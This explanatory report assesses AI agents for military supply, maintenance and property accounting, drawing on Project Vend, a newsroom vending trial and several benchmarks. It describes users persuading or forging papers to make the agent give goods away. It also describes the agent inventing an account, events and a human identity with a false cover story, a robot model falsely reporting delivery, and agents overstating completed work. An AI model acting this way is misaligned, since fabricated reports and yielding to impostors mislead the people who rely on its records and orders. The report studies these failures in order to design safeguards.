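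The impossible transfers did little damage because the software rejected them. It accepted the 80 surplus units and the trip with four because both were valid orders. Checking orders as they are entered therefore catches the most obvious mistakes, but an army would need separate limits for orders that are valid but wasteful, such as a block on buying any item with more than a year's supply in stock.

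Experience did not reliably help the agents either. All five models had lower average daily growth in assets late in the run than early on. Conditions also changed over the period, so the agents may still have learned something despite the decline.

### What other retail benchmarks add

Three other 2026 benchmarks of similar work only partly support the AutoVend results. In *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seven models ran a simulated supermarket with 96 products for up to 180 days, and two lasted the full period. The best, GPT-5.5, finished with a net worth of 24,351, less than the 30,000 it started with. Zhang and colleagues report only each model's best run. A hand-written policy reached 131,510, but the comparison is not fair because the policy could read parts of the simulation that were hidden from the models.

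The more useful finding is that the agents in those selected runs looked at or changed only one to eight products a day, while the hand-written policy dealt with 38. Even the most attentive agent missed about a third of the products that were selling best or had run out. A military stock list can have thousands of lines, and a program that loops through every line avoids this problem.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run an online store for a simulated year, each under two kinds of scaffolding. By contrast with AutoVend, ten of the 16 combinations earned more than a rule-based program. However, that program was much simpler than AutoVend's. It removed inactive products and filled the gaps from a daily market report. The store also held no stock, because suppliers shipped each order directly, so there was no reserve to calculate. Together, the two benchmarks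 suggest that agents can beat a crude rule fairly often, but that a proper inventory formula is much harder to beat.

Three people with no online selling experience averaged 217,610 yuan in MerchantBench, while the best AI combination averaged 59,460. One reason may be that many agents gradually stopped working. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the store could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of its 523 remaining opportunities to act.

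*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on running up to four online stores for a year. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 yuan into 1.43 million on average, while four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. The top earner ranked only 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers, so profit again hid a weakness that would matter to a supply officer. The 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers showed no clear sign that 16 of the models had learned to bargain the price down over the year.

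### Orders that pass through several levels

In all these tests, one agent makes the decisions, but military supply has several levels. Units order from a supporting warehouse, the warehouse from a depot, and the depot from manufacturers. The beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, has the same structure. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and a shipment typically takes two weeks. Players who forget what they have already ordered tend to order again, and the swings in orders grow from one level to the next, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

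In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues put language models in all four roles and compared them with more than 100 students. With no special preparation, GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the student teams', and Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had costs 77% lower. The best configuration cut costs by up to 80%.

The averages again hide the bad runs. Over 30 runs, GPT-5 mini had a mean cost of 3,927 and a worst cost of 8,644. Long and colleagues then kept customer demand identical from run to run with Qwen-3 4B, so that any difference in orders had to come from the agents. They compared the variation at neighbouring levels in the same week:

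amplification = variance of orders across runs at one level ÷ variance across runs at the level below

A value above 1 means the decisions become less predictable further up the chain. The retailer's orders hardly varied, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely, and the spread grew over time. The researchers asked the model for 10 or even 100 answers and took the most common one, but this did not help, so random variation in single answers is an unlikely cause.

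Giving each agent a fixed budget cut total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, because an agent that had run out of stock could no longer respond with a huge order. An army could use the same limit in peacetime. In the first week of a war, though, a huge order may be right, so someone would need the authority to lift the limit quickly.

### Stocking for readiness

A shop compares the profit on a sale with the cost of holding the goods. A military planner can start instead from a readiness target, such as having 90% of trucks able to move, and look for the cheapest stock that meets it. Logisticians call this readiness-based sparing. In its simplest form, the planner assumes that each missing part keeps one truck off the road. One more spare then prevents a backorder only if demand during the resupply period exceeds the stock already held:

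benefit per dollar = probability that demand exceeds current stock ÷ price of the part

The planner buys the part with the highest value, recalculates, and continues until the fleet meets the target or the money runs out. Suppose a unit can buy a $50 sensor, for which it expects 0.2 requests per resupply period, and a $400 alternator, for which it expects one. Under a Poisson distribution, the purchases come in this order:

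| Next purchase | Chance that the unit will need it | Backorders avoided per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor | 18.1% | 3.63 |
| First alternator | 63.2% | 1.58 |
| Second alternator | 26.4% | 0.66 |
| Second sensor | 1.8% | 0.35 |

The sensor comes first, even though the unit will probably not use it. A shopkeeper would drop a product that sold once in five delivery periods, and AutoVend's baseline, which chooses products by their sales, might well do the same. Kimi K3's purchases of goods with no recent sales were a mistake in a snack business, but buying such goods can be sound in a parts store. A planner therefore cannot reuse the agents or the baseline from these tests by changing only the catalogue.

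The planner must also decide where to keep the reserve. If 20 sites have equally variable and independent demand, one central reserve can be about 22% of the combined size of 20 separate ones (1 ÷ √20), because busy weeks at some sites tend to be offset by quiet weeks at others. In war, demand is not independent, since an offensive raises it at many sites at once. A central reserve also helps only if transport can get through, and Sonnet's customers found machines empty while the goods sat in the warehouse.

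### When to call an optimiser

An agent can pass its estimates to an optimiser, a program that calculates order quantities by formula, instead of working out the quantities itself. AutoVend's agents could query their records but had no ready-made optimiser, so the benchmark's results do not show how well an agent could do with one.

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested two versions of that combination on 1,320 inventory problems. With Gemini 3 Flash, both did better than a standard formula or the model alone. On a scale where 1 is an unattainable ideal, the formula averaged 0.445 and the model deciding alone averaged 0.494. The average was 0.501 when the model only supplied forecasts to the formula, and 0.538 when it could override the formula's recommendation.

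The model was weak at adjusting its stock to the cost of running out. Baek and colleagues raised the critical ratio from 0.50 to 0.95, roughly the step from the snack towards the fuel pump. With the formula, the share of periods that ended with leftover stock rose from 47% to 60%. With the model alone, it rose only from 74% to 76%, so the model treated cheap and costly shortages almost alike. Explaining the formula to the model may not be enough to fix this. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found that ordering biases persisted in GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model even when they had the optimal formula. Those models are old, but it is still safer to have a separate program do the arithmetic.

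The best combination depends on whether deliveries are reliable. When delivery times were fixed, it worked best to have the model forecast demand and the formula set the quantity. The model was good at detecting shifts in demand and seasonal patterns, such as higher swimwear sales in summer. When demand varied randomly without shifting, the model sometimes mistook the variation for a real change, and the formula alone did better. An agent therefore adds little to the formula for routine parts with a steady history. It is more useful when a unit receives new vehicles or moves to a desert, because past demand is then less useful for predicting what the unit will need.

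The ranking reversed when delivery times varied and a quarter of all orders never arrived. The formula alone scored 0.154, and adding the model's forecasts raised its score only to 0.218. A model that could override the formula scored 0.385. The formula subtracts everything in transit from its next order and could not recognise a lost shipment, so it kept subtracting goods that would never arrive. The model could identify a lost order and replace it.

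The formula failed because its figure for goods in transit was wrong, much as the Navy's records were, so unreliable supply does not by itself justify letting the agent set the quantities. An agent could report the overdue shipment, have someone check whether it had arrived unrecorded, and run the formula again with the corrected figure. Baek and colleagues did not test that arrangement, but it would leave the agent with the part of the job it did well. A person could also make the final decision. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, people who saw both the formula's and the model's recommendations before ordering averaged 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model using the formula without a person on the same problems.

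## Answering requests: discounts, false claims and priority

Before issuing a part, a supply clerk has to know who is asking, whether that person's unit is allowed to have it, and who else needs it. Claudius had an easier job, because it could sell to anyone who paid, but customers still talked it into giving away many of its goods.

### Discounts for almost everyone

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's employees pressed Claudius over Slack into giving them discount codes. Many others then used those discounts to lower prices Claudius had already quoted. Claudius also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube, which is a small, very heavy block of metal. One employee had requested a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then asked for them too. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost. According to Anthropic, the shop's net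 worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of the cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that employees made up about 99% of the customers, Claudius called this an excellent point. After further discussion, it announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could do this because it still controlled the checkout prices. If Anthropic had put the new rule into the checkout software, customers could not have talked Claudius into giving them a discount.

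Claudius refused when employees ordered sensitive items or tried to get instructions for making harmful substances. A supply clerk's hard cases are different because the item, such as a fuel pump, is harmless, and the clerk must decide whether the person asking may have it. A model cannot tell that from the request alone, so Claudius's refusals are weak evidence that an agent would withhold a fuel pump from a company that isn't entitled to it.

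### A false election and a forged board decision

In the second phase, staff voted on a name for the agent that would be chief executive. One employee told Claudius, without offering evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion, and Claudius accepted this. The same employee then proposed working the colleague's name into the title, and Claudius announced that the colleague was now the elected chief executive. The people running the experiment had to step in and give the post to Seymour Cash, as Anthropic reported in December 2025.

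The agents also did not check whether customers' requests were legal. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash looked up wholesale prices, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders try the shop in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern, the journalist who stocked the machine, described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished. The first setup used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from the first phase. According to Slashdot's summary of the story, *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius began with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase without approval.

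Claudius kept to the rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel. Then the newspaper let in almost 70 journalists. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and Claudius eventually announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last one day. The newspaper's director of data journalism told Claudius to stop charging, citing a company rule that did not exist, and Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, supposedly for marketing, as well as a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away.

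By then Claudius had lost more than $1,000. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which may be why Slashdot's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. A PlayStation costs far more than the $80 spending limit, so a person presumably approved the order. A spending limit does little good if the person who reviews the exceptions approves them.

After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added an AI supervisor, Seymour Cash. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices and special orders. Then the reporter from the Soviet conversation returned with forged company papers and the minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to these, the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and halted all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour, who accepted the news after they discussed it. Everything became free again, so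 the better model and the supervisor had only delayed the collapse.

As in the office shop, the trial's customers were trying to break it, which limits what it shows. The models are also out of date. A later model, Sonnet 5.5, ran AutoVend's machines, but AutoVend has no customers who write in with requests. E-Commerce Bench offers some indirect evidence from 2026, since its most profitable model was poor at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Resisting a dishonest seller is a different skill from resisting a persuasive customer, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more profitable model is harder to fool.

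### Why the agents gave way

Anthropic suspects that the trouble came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. That explanation fits the discounts well, but it fits less well with an incident in which a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online. Claudius replied only that it would bear the request in mind, whereas an agent that was simply eager to please would have ordered the drinks.

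Missing cost data explains some of the losses on the cubes, but not the decision to give cubes away, because an agent doesn't need cost data to know that a free cube loses money. Weeks with a loss became rare in the second phase, when Claudius had cost data, although Anthropic made other changes too.

Claudius's instructions also lacked detail. The part that Anthropic published told it to make a profit from popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. That goal doesn't settle who qualifies for a discount or who may change the rules. Anthropic found that better prompts and the arrival of Seymour Cash reduced unwise discounts, but its employees were growing tired of asking for discounts at about the same time.

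Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested another cause for what happened in the newsroom. Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its context window filled up with conversation. This would explain why it was strict with a few people but gave way after 140 messages. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use.

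None of these explanations fully accounts for Claudius's response to the forged board papers. A hard-headed manager with a perfect memory and clear instructions would also obey the board, just as a good supply sergeant would obey a written order from the battalion commander. Claudius needed a reliable list of the directors and a way to ask them whether the papers were real. Firmer training and better prompts should reduce the discounts, but to stop impostors an army would need a way to check who issued an order.

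### How military supply ranks requests

Every request in the US military supply system carries a priority from 01 to 15, which combines the importance of the unit with the urgency of its need. Higher authorities, not the unit itself, set its level of importance. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Supply Chain Materiel Management Procedures* (2024), the Secretary of Defense approves the top level, I, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assigns levels II to V or lets the services do so.

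The unit decides how urgent its need is. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Priority Designators, Standard and Required Delivery Dates* (2015) defines three levels of urgency. Level A means the unit cannot carry out its mission without the item, or will become unable to within 15 days (20 if overseas). Level B means it can carry out the mission, but less well. Level C covers scheduled repairs, ordinary restocking and everything else.

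| Urgency of the need | Unit at level I | Unit at level II | Unit at level III | Unit at level IV | Unit at level V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cannot do its mission | 01 | 02 | 03 | 07 | 08 |
| B: can do it less well | 04 | 05 | 06 | 09 | 10 |
| C: routine | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |

A unit can normally use only the three numbers in its own column, but its choice among them greatly affects its request's place in the queue. The least important unit's most urgent request, at 08, comes ahead of a routine request from the most important unit, at 11. Requests at priorities 01 to 03 can also get handling around the clock, while those at lower priorities normally wait for working hours.

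An agent can look up the column in a database but not the row, because the row depends on circumstances such as a broken truck or tomorrow's mission, which the unit knows far more about than the warehouse does. The rules therefore make the commander responsible for the claim. Commanders must review every level A request before it goes to the supplier, and may delegate this review only in writing.

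### When everything is urgent

Units have often overstated their urgency. GAO's *Need for Improvements in the Federal Supply Service's Priority Requisitioning System* (1978) found invalid priority codes on 79% of the high-priority requests it sampled from civilian and military customers in three regions. In 1991, GAO reported that customers had asked for priority service on 43% of the roughly 3 million requests one military supply centre filled in fiscal 1989. The rules gave customers one day to get a priority request to the centre, but 61% of these requests took longer. About 149,000 took more than 18 days, the limit for the entire process within the continental United States.

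A late request may still have been urgent, since paperwork can cause delays. Other cases are harder to excuse. One foreign customer ordered a single AA battery, worth 13 cents, at high priority. The Army required high priority for all the first spare parts that came with new equipment, whether or not anyone needed them soon, and a depot stored some of those parts for up to 363 days. The Department of Defense agreed to end that policy.

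These figures are decades old and don't show the current rate, but units had a clear incentive to overstate urgency. Faster service cost them nothing extra, and a unit that marked its requests honestly would wait behind units that did not. GAO recommended charging for priority service, and the Department asked for time to look at alternatives. An agent that accepted every claim of urgency would make the problem worse, because when a warehouse treats all requests as urgent, the truly urgent ones get no priority.

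Software can catch part of the abuse. Under the 2015 rules, an automated system checks requests that use the level I column of the table against a list of units entitled to use that column. If the unit is not on the list, the system lowers a priority of 04 to 06 and a priority of 11 to 13. It lets most 01 requests through without delay and flags them for investigation afterwards. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Unauthorized Priority Designator Assignment Report* (2019) describes a monthly list of suspected cases.

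None of this shows whether a unit on the list is exaggerating. An agent could help by noticing that a company marks every request A, or that its last "urgent" order is still sitting in a depot, and asking the commander about it. Claudius's history is a reason not to let the agent change the priority itself, since a persuasive reply might be enough to sway it.

### Checking who is asking

Only an organisation with a Department of Defense activity address code can submit a request. The Defense Logistics Agency's *DoD Activity Address Directory* (2023) describes the directory of these codes as a single authoritative source for identifying organisations and their addresses. According to the agency's *DLMS Introductory Training*, each code is also limited to certain uses, so some allow an organisation to order goods while others serve only as a delivery or billing address. An agent can therefore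 look up whether a unit exists instead of judging for itself.

The lookup is useful only if a failed check stops the order. GAO's *Department of the Army* (2000) found that 15% of the Army codes marked as unauthorised for ordering had been used to order new property, worth more than $2.6 billion over five years. The supply system still filled these orders. GAO blamed poorly trained staff and a lack of controls. The code also identifies only an organisation, so the warehouse still has to check that the sender is on the unit's list of authorised people.

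### The agency that did not exist

People can fail at these checks even when they have time to make them. GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) describes an undercover test of the Defense Logistics Agency programme that gives surplus military equipment to law enforcement agencies. According to The Marshall Project's *How Fake Cops Got $1.2 Million in Real Weapons* (2017), GAO began the test after finding an illegitimate agency that had gained approval by applying as a federal body.

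Late in 2016, GAO investigators applied in the name of a federal law enforcement agency they had invented. Programme staff asked for corrections and later for the law that gave the agency its powers, so the investigators made one up. Staff corresponded only by e-mail, never telephoned the agency or its supposed headquarters, and approved the application in early 2017.

The investigators then requested more than 100 controlled items worth an estimated $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs. They received approval in less than a week. An investigator with false identification collected the goods from three sites. Staff at two of the sites did not check the identification, and one site handed over 51 infrared illuminators when the paperwork listed 48.

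Invented documents were enough to fool people here, as they were to fool the agent in the newsroom, so an army cannot solve the problem just by replacing the agent with a person. The two cases do not show whether people or agents are easier to fool, because each is a single test and the procedures were very different.

The Defense Logistics Agency's (DLA) main remedy was to make staff rely on more than the applicant's own papers. From November 2017, each participating federal agency had to sign a memorandum with DLA and have a coordinator appointed in writing by a senior executive. DLA also introduced a fuller application form and stricter vetting, and trained staff to check identification and quantities before releasing goods. Its inspector general ran seven probes between December 2017 and March 2018 and judged the changes effective. GAO has closed all four of its recommendations as implemented.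 However, the inspector general is part of DLA, so its findings are weaker evidence than a second undercover test by GAO would be.

### Four alternators before dawn

Units do not always order through the normal channel. The DoD Office of Inspector General recommended that the Army review $23.1 million in orders placed in fiscal 2020 on FedMall, a government shopping site, to find out whether there was a valid need for the items. A warehouse agent would also get requests by chat and e-mail, some of them for real emergencies.

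Suppose the warehouse has four alternators left for a certain truck. At ten in the evening, the agent receives a chat message from someone who gives a captain's name. The sender says the captain's company needs all four for a convoy that leaves at six, the commander has approved the request, the ordering system is down, and the paperwork will follow in the morning. A real request on the night before a convoy could look exactly like this. The agent can break the request into questions that it does not have to answer by judgement.

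| Question | Where the answer comes from | Answer at ten o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| May the company order parts? | Activity address directory | Yes |
| May the sender order for the company? | The unit's list of authorised people, and a call to the number on file | Not yet confirmed |
| How important is the unit? | Its assigned level | III |
| Is the need at level A? | The commander's review | No record of one; if confirmed, the priority is 03 |
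| Are four alternators available? | Stock records and open requests | Four on hand, but another unit has asked for two at priority 02 |

Even if the message is entirely true, the company should get only two alternators tonight, because the request with priority 02 comes first. If the warehouse software allocates stock by priority, no message to the agent can change the allocation. An officer authorized to override the priority order could still change it, but would have to sign for the decision.

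The agent's judgement is useful for the rest of the work. It can ask how many trucks are out of action, notice that the company ordered the same part last week, and look for a substitute or for two more alternators at the next warehouse. It can draft the request so that the captain only has to confirm it. While it waits, it can reserve two alternators, because it can cancel a reservation but cannot recover parts that a stranger has already taken.

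Meanwhile the agent should contact the company through the number in its own records, not one that the sender supplies. If the commander confirms the need, the two alternators can leave that night. If the ordering system really is down, a duty officer can approve the release and the agent can enter it later. The agent should still make the check during an outage, since an impostor would probably claim an outage too. But the check has to be quick, because units with real emergencies will find a way around it if it regularly takes until morning.

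The agent should also base its reply to the captain on the records. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up, and one morning a journalist went looking for cash beside the newsroom machine because Claudius had told her it was there. If a logistics agent reports alternators that don't exist, a captain who sends a truck across the base at midnight to fetch them loses time that the convoy may need.

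## Maintenance: diagnosing faults, ordering parts and signing off work

None of the shop experiments tested equipment maintenance, so they provide less evidence about a motor pool than about supply or property records. Other studies have tested language models on parts of maintenance, mostly on building equipment and in simulation. For several steps, those studies are better evidence than the shop experiments.

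Suppose a truck won't start. Getting it back on the road takes six steps, and only ordering the part closely resembles shop work.

| Step | What someone must do for the truck | Closest shop task |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Find out why it won't start | Working out why sales have fallen (weak match) |
| Scheduling | Decide when to repair it and who will do the work | Deciding when to restock a machine (weak match) |
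| Parts ordering | Get the right part | Ordering goods from a supplier (close match) |
| Physical work | Take out the old part and fit the new one | Telling a person or sub-agent to fill the machine (partial match) |
| Inspection | Check that the repair worked and the truck is safe | Asking the sub-agent what it did (weak match) |
| Record | Write down the fault, the repair and the truck's condition | Keeping notes and stock figures (partial match) |

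### Finding the fault

The shop experiments include one case of misdiagnosis. In the second-shortest Claude 3.5 Sonnet run of Vending-Bench, sales were poor because the agent had not understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed the location. Backlund and Petersson report that it then looked up the permits for a new spot, tried to get a tax number for the business and set up meetings about other sites and business models. It could instead have asked its sub-agent what was in the machine. Moving would have cost money without improving sales, because the machine would have been just as empty at the new site.

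That was one run by an old model. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) tested diagnosis directly on a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. The agent receives readings from eight sensors and guesses the fault. If the guess is wrong, the agent gets the result of one action it chose, such as descaling the machine, and one new sensor reading. It then guesses again, up to ten times.

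Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 12 models, identified the fault on its first guess 61.1% of the time. The leading models needed fewer than two guesses on average, while guessing at random without repeats would take five. Two small Nvidia models did worse than this, partly because they lost track of what they had already tried. They ran out of guesses much less often once the prompt listed the remaining faults.

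Mistakes matter less in this test than in a workshop. In the simulation, the agent learns at once whether it has found the fault, and a wrong guess only uses up a turn. With a real truck, it learns that it was wrong after someone has fitted the part, and McCabe and colleagues point out that a wrong action can also damage the equipment. Their results suggest that inconsistent first guesses are an easily checked warning sign. When a model's first guesses at the same problem varied a lot, it took 4.85 turns on average to find the fault, compared with 2.46 when they were consistent. A unit could ask an agent the same question several times and, if the answers differ, have a mechanic take a look before ordering anything.

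When a machine's sensors raise an alarm, someone has to decide what to do about it. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) turns 118 alarm rules for equipment such as boilers and chillers into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about the right response. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.6%, averaged across types of equipment, while nine practitioners averaged 45.0%. The human sample is small, and the questions cover 16 types of equipment, more than most technicians work on.

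Another test makes the model's lead over the practitioners less reassuring. The researchers reversed comparison signs in the alarm conditions, so that "greater than" became "less than", and added "none of the above" as an option. The original answer no longer followed from the condition, but Claude Opus 4.6 still chose it 63% of the time. None of the eight models tested chose "none of the above" on more than 24% of the questions. An overinflated tyre and an underinflated one need opposite treatment, but a model that mainly recognises an alarm's general pattern could recommend the same treatment for both. Newer models are now available, but a unit should test any of them this way before relying on its advice.

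### Forecasting failures is a different job

Most of what armed forces call predictive maintenance is statistical software that uses sensor data, such as vibration or temperature, to estimate how long a part will last or how likely it is to fail. This software does not order anything, but an agent could read the estimate, check when the vehicle is next free, open a work order (the instruction to do a job and the record of it) and request the part. *Industrial Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, lists scheduling and spare-parts coordination among the tasks of maintenance agents.

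The US military has been slow to adopt even the statistical part. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), the Department of Defense spends nearly $90 billion a year maintaining weapon systems. It issued an interim policy on predictive maintenance in 2002 and told the services in 2007 to begin. Fifteen years later, they were running pilot programmes but still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. They also did not always choose equipment systematically. Army Technology, a trade publication, quotes GAO's finding that the Air Force picked aircraft such as the B-1 bomber and KC-135 tanker partly because the officers or offices that maintained them had argued for it.

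Army and Navy officials told GAO that forecasts may have prevented some accidents involving the Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 fighter. These cases are encouraging, but the services generally did not measure how well the forecasts worked. Without counts of false alarms and missed failures, nobody can tell whether the program predicts failures well or made so many predictions that a few were right by chance.

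By January 2026, GAO had closed nine of its 16 recommendations as implemented. Six of the seven still open concern measuring or monitoring results. The Navy has made the most progress in this area, with plans that track maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures, and a dashboard it has already built. The Army expects its first formal programmes in fiscal 2027. In much of the military, an agent that opened work orders today would therefore be acting on forecasts whose quality has not been measured.

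The services have begun letting units use forecasts to order some parts before the old ones break, which makes sense if the forecasts are good. Forecasts also give units a new way to claim level A urgency, which covers failures expected soon as well as those that have already happened. A warehouse would therefore need to know how often such forecasts come true.

Either the prediction software or the agent using it can make errors. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 99 tasks involving aircraft engines, motors, batteries and other equipment, and gave them 39 tools, many of them established prediction programs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 80.8% of the tasks with the tools and 25% without them, so most of its success depended on the conventional software. Even with the tools, its estimates of remaining engine life were off by an average of 14.8 operating cycles, compared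 with 10.5 for a published method.

Most failures happened because agents called the right tools in the wrong order or stopped too early. Task completion also fell from 84.1% on familiar equipment to 42.7% when agents moved from bearings to motors, so an army would have to test an agent again before moving it from trucks to generators. The test is probably easier than real work because, for some tasks, the correct answers came from the same algorithms that the agents could call.

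*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, a 2026 paper, criticizes benchmarks in this field for mostly measuring whether a model can solve problems or use tools. A maintenance officer needs to know whether adding the model gives better answers than the tools alone. For engine life, Li and colleagues compared the agent with a published method, not with its tools alone, so their results do not show whether adding the model improved the answers.

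### Work orders and the wrong part

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of an agent handling maintenance paperwork. It set agents 141 tasks about four chillers and two air-handling units in data centres, and gave them access to 2.3 million sensor readings and 11 years of work orders. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, completing 65% of the tasks when it chose each step after seeing the result of the last. It completed 38% when it had to plan all the steps in advance.

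IBM's small Granite model completed 18 of 22 tasks that involved linking faults to sensors, but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks. A model that diagnoses faults well may therefore not be able to manage the repair. Letting agents ask for clarification raised one Meta model's completion rate from 59% to 66%. These models are old by now. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that the benchmark had grown to 467 tasks by May 2026, and that agents still tended to fail when they had to count across documents or combine several sources. Checking a truck's repair history against its open orders also requires combining sources.

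A wrong diagnosis wastes time and money once the agent orders a part based on it. In an invented example, a truck makes no sound when the driver turns the key. The agent finds several failed starter motors in the fleet's records and orders a new starter, which takes ten days to arrive. The actual fault is in a relay, a small switch that sends power to the starter, and a replacement relay takes three days. A mechanic with a voltmeter could have found within minutes that no power was reaching the starter.

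| Day | The agent orders from the records | A mechanic tests first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Orders a starter | Finds the bad relay and orders a new one |
| 3 | Truck waits | Relay arrives, and the truck runs |
| 10 | Starter arrives | Truck in service |
| 11 | Mechanic fits the starter, the truck still won't start, and a test leads to the relay | Truck in service |
| 14 | Relay arrives, and the truck runs | Truck in service |

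The truck is out of service for 14 days instead of three. If the commander values each day at $300, as in the fuel-pump example, the extra 11 days cost $3,300, not counting the mechanic's wasted work. The test that prevents this delay takes minutes. If each wrong diagnosis added 11 days, even an agent that was right nine times in ten would add an average of 1.1 days per fault.

A wrong diagnosis can cause problems even after the truck is repaired. If the work order lists an unneeded new starter as part of the fix, the parts planner sees demand for starters and may stock more of them. A failure-prediction program that learns from the same records will count the healthy starter as a failed one. The agent may also find this case the next time a truck won't start and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

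A unit far from its depot may not have a mechanic free to test everything, so the agent could list the likely causes instead of naming one, and the unit could order the cheap relay along with the starter. The espresso-machine results support this, since the best models' first guess was often wrong but they usually found the fault soon afterwards. The mechanic would still have to find out which part the truck needed before fitting either.

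### Work that only looks finished

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a study from Andon Labs, put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot that had to deliver butter in an office. The robot had a camera and a map but no arms, and it handled the low-level driving itself, so the test mainly measured the models' judgement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its attempts across six tasks. Three people who steered the same robot through a web page averaged 95%.

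One of the tasks closely resembles signing off a repair. The robot had to wait for the recipient to confirm taking the butter before it returned to its charger. The models managed this in 10% of attempts and the people in 67%. xAI's Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and set off for the charger six seconds later, before anyone could reply. Each model had only five attempts, and the models are now a year old. More recent evidence is thin and mixed. Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026), a short news item, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the best human team, which had worked with an older Claude a year earlier. The dog still failed to fetch a ball.

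Agents also claim too much in paperwork. When Patel and colleagues had software search 881 of their agents' work logs for new kinds of failure, it flagged 122 cases of an agent overstating what it had completed. In a workshop, such an agent might close a work order because the part has arrived and the mechanic has booked two hours of labour, without checking that the repair is finished. This is the same mistake as counting a delivery as received because its due date has come, but here it could send a driver out in a truck with loose wheel nuts.

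The person who inspected the truck should sign the record. By signing, they state that they looked at this truck, at this time, and found it fit to use. An agent can know that a mechanic reported the work as done, but if it signs, it claims direct knowledge it doesn't have. A supervisor who signs from a desk does the same. Having the inspector sign also gives investigators someone to question after an accident. It gives the inspector a personal reason to look properly, because an inspector, unlike an agent, can lose their qualification or face a court.

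Sensors weaken this argument for some checks. If the truck starts and its computer reports a healthy voltage, an agent could record both more reliably than a tired mechanic. Those readings show that the relay works, but they don't show whether the mechanic reconnected a brake line or left a spanner in the engine bay. The agent can attach the readings to the record, labelled as sensor data, and leave the judgement about the whole truck to the inspector.

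People also sign for work they have not checked, and an agent could make this worse by filling in every field so that the inspector only has to press a button. Agents have also invented records, so a plausible torque figure on the form is weak evidence that anyone measured it. The software should leave the measurements blank until the inspector enters them or a connected tool supplies them, and should refuse to close the work order without a signature. Requiring a signature can leave a repaired truck waiting for an inspector. The agent can help reduce that wait, without certifying anything, by booking the inspector for the day the part is due and moving the appointment if the delivery is late.

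## Property accountability: true records and responsible people

When a radio goes missing, the unit checks its property records to see who signed for it, and that person may have to pay. The records therefore have to be accurate about which handovers happened and who took part. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius invented a payment account and several events, and for about a day it claimed to be human.

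### What Claudius made up

The invented account was with Venmo, the app Claudius actually used to receive payments. Anyone could have caught this factual error in a minute by comparing Claudius's payment instructions with the shop's real account details.

The identity episode began on the afternoon of March 31, 2025, with the conversation about restocking with Sarah, the employee who did not exist. Overnight, Claudius wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it promised to deliver customers' orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic employees pointed out that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything, Claudius tried to send many e-mails to the company's security staff.

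By then it was April 1, and Claudius used the date to explain its behavior. Its internal notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic security in which it was supposedly told that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened. Claudius told the employees this story, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

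Claudius made three kinds of mistake here, and a property office would need a different check for each.

| Mistake | In the shop | In a property office | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
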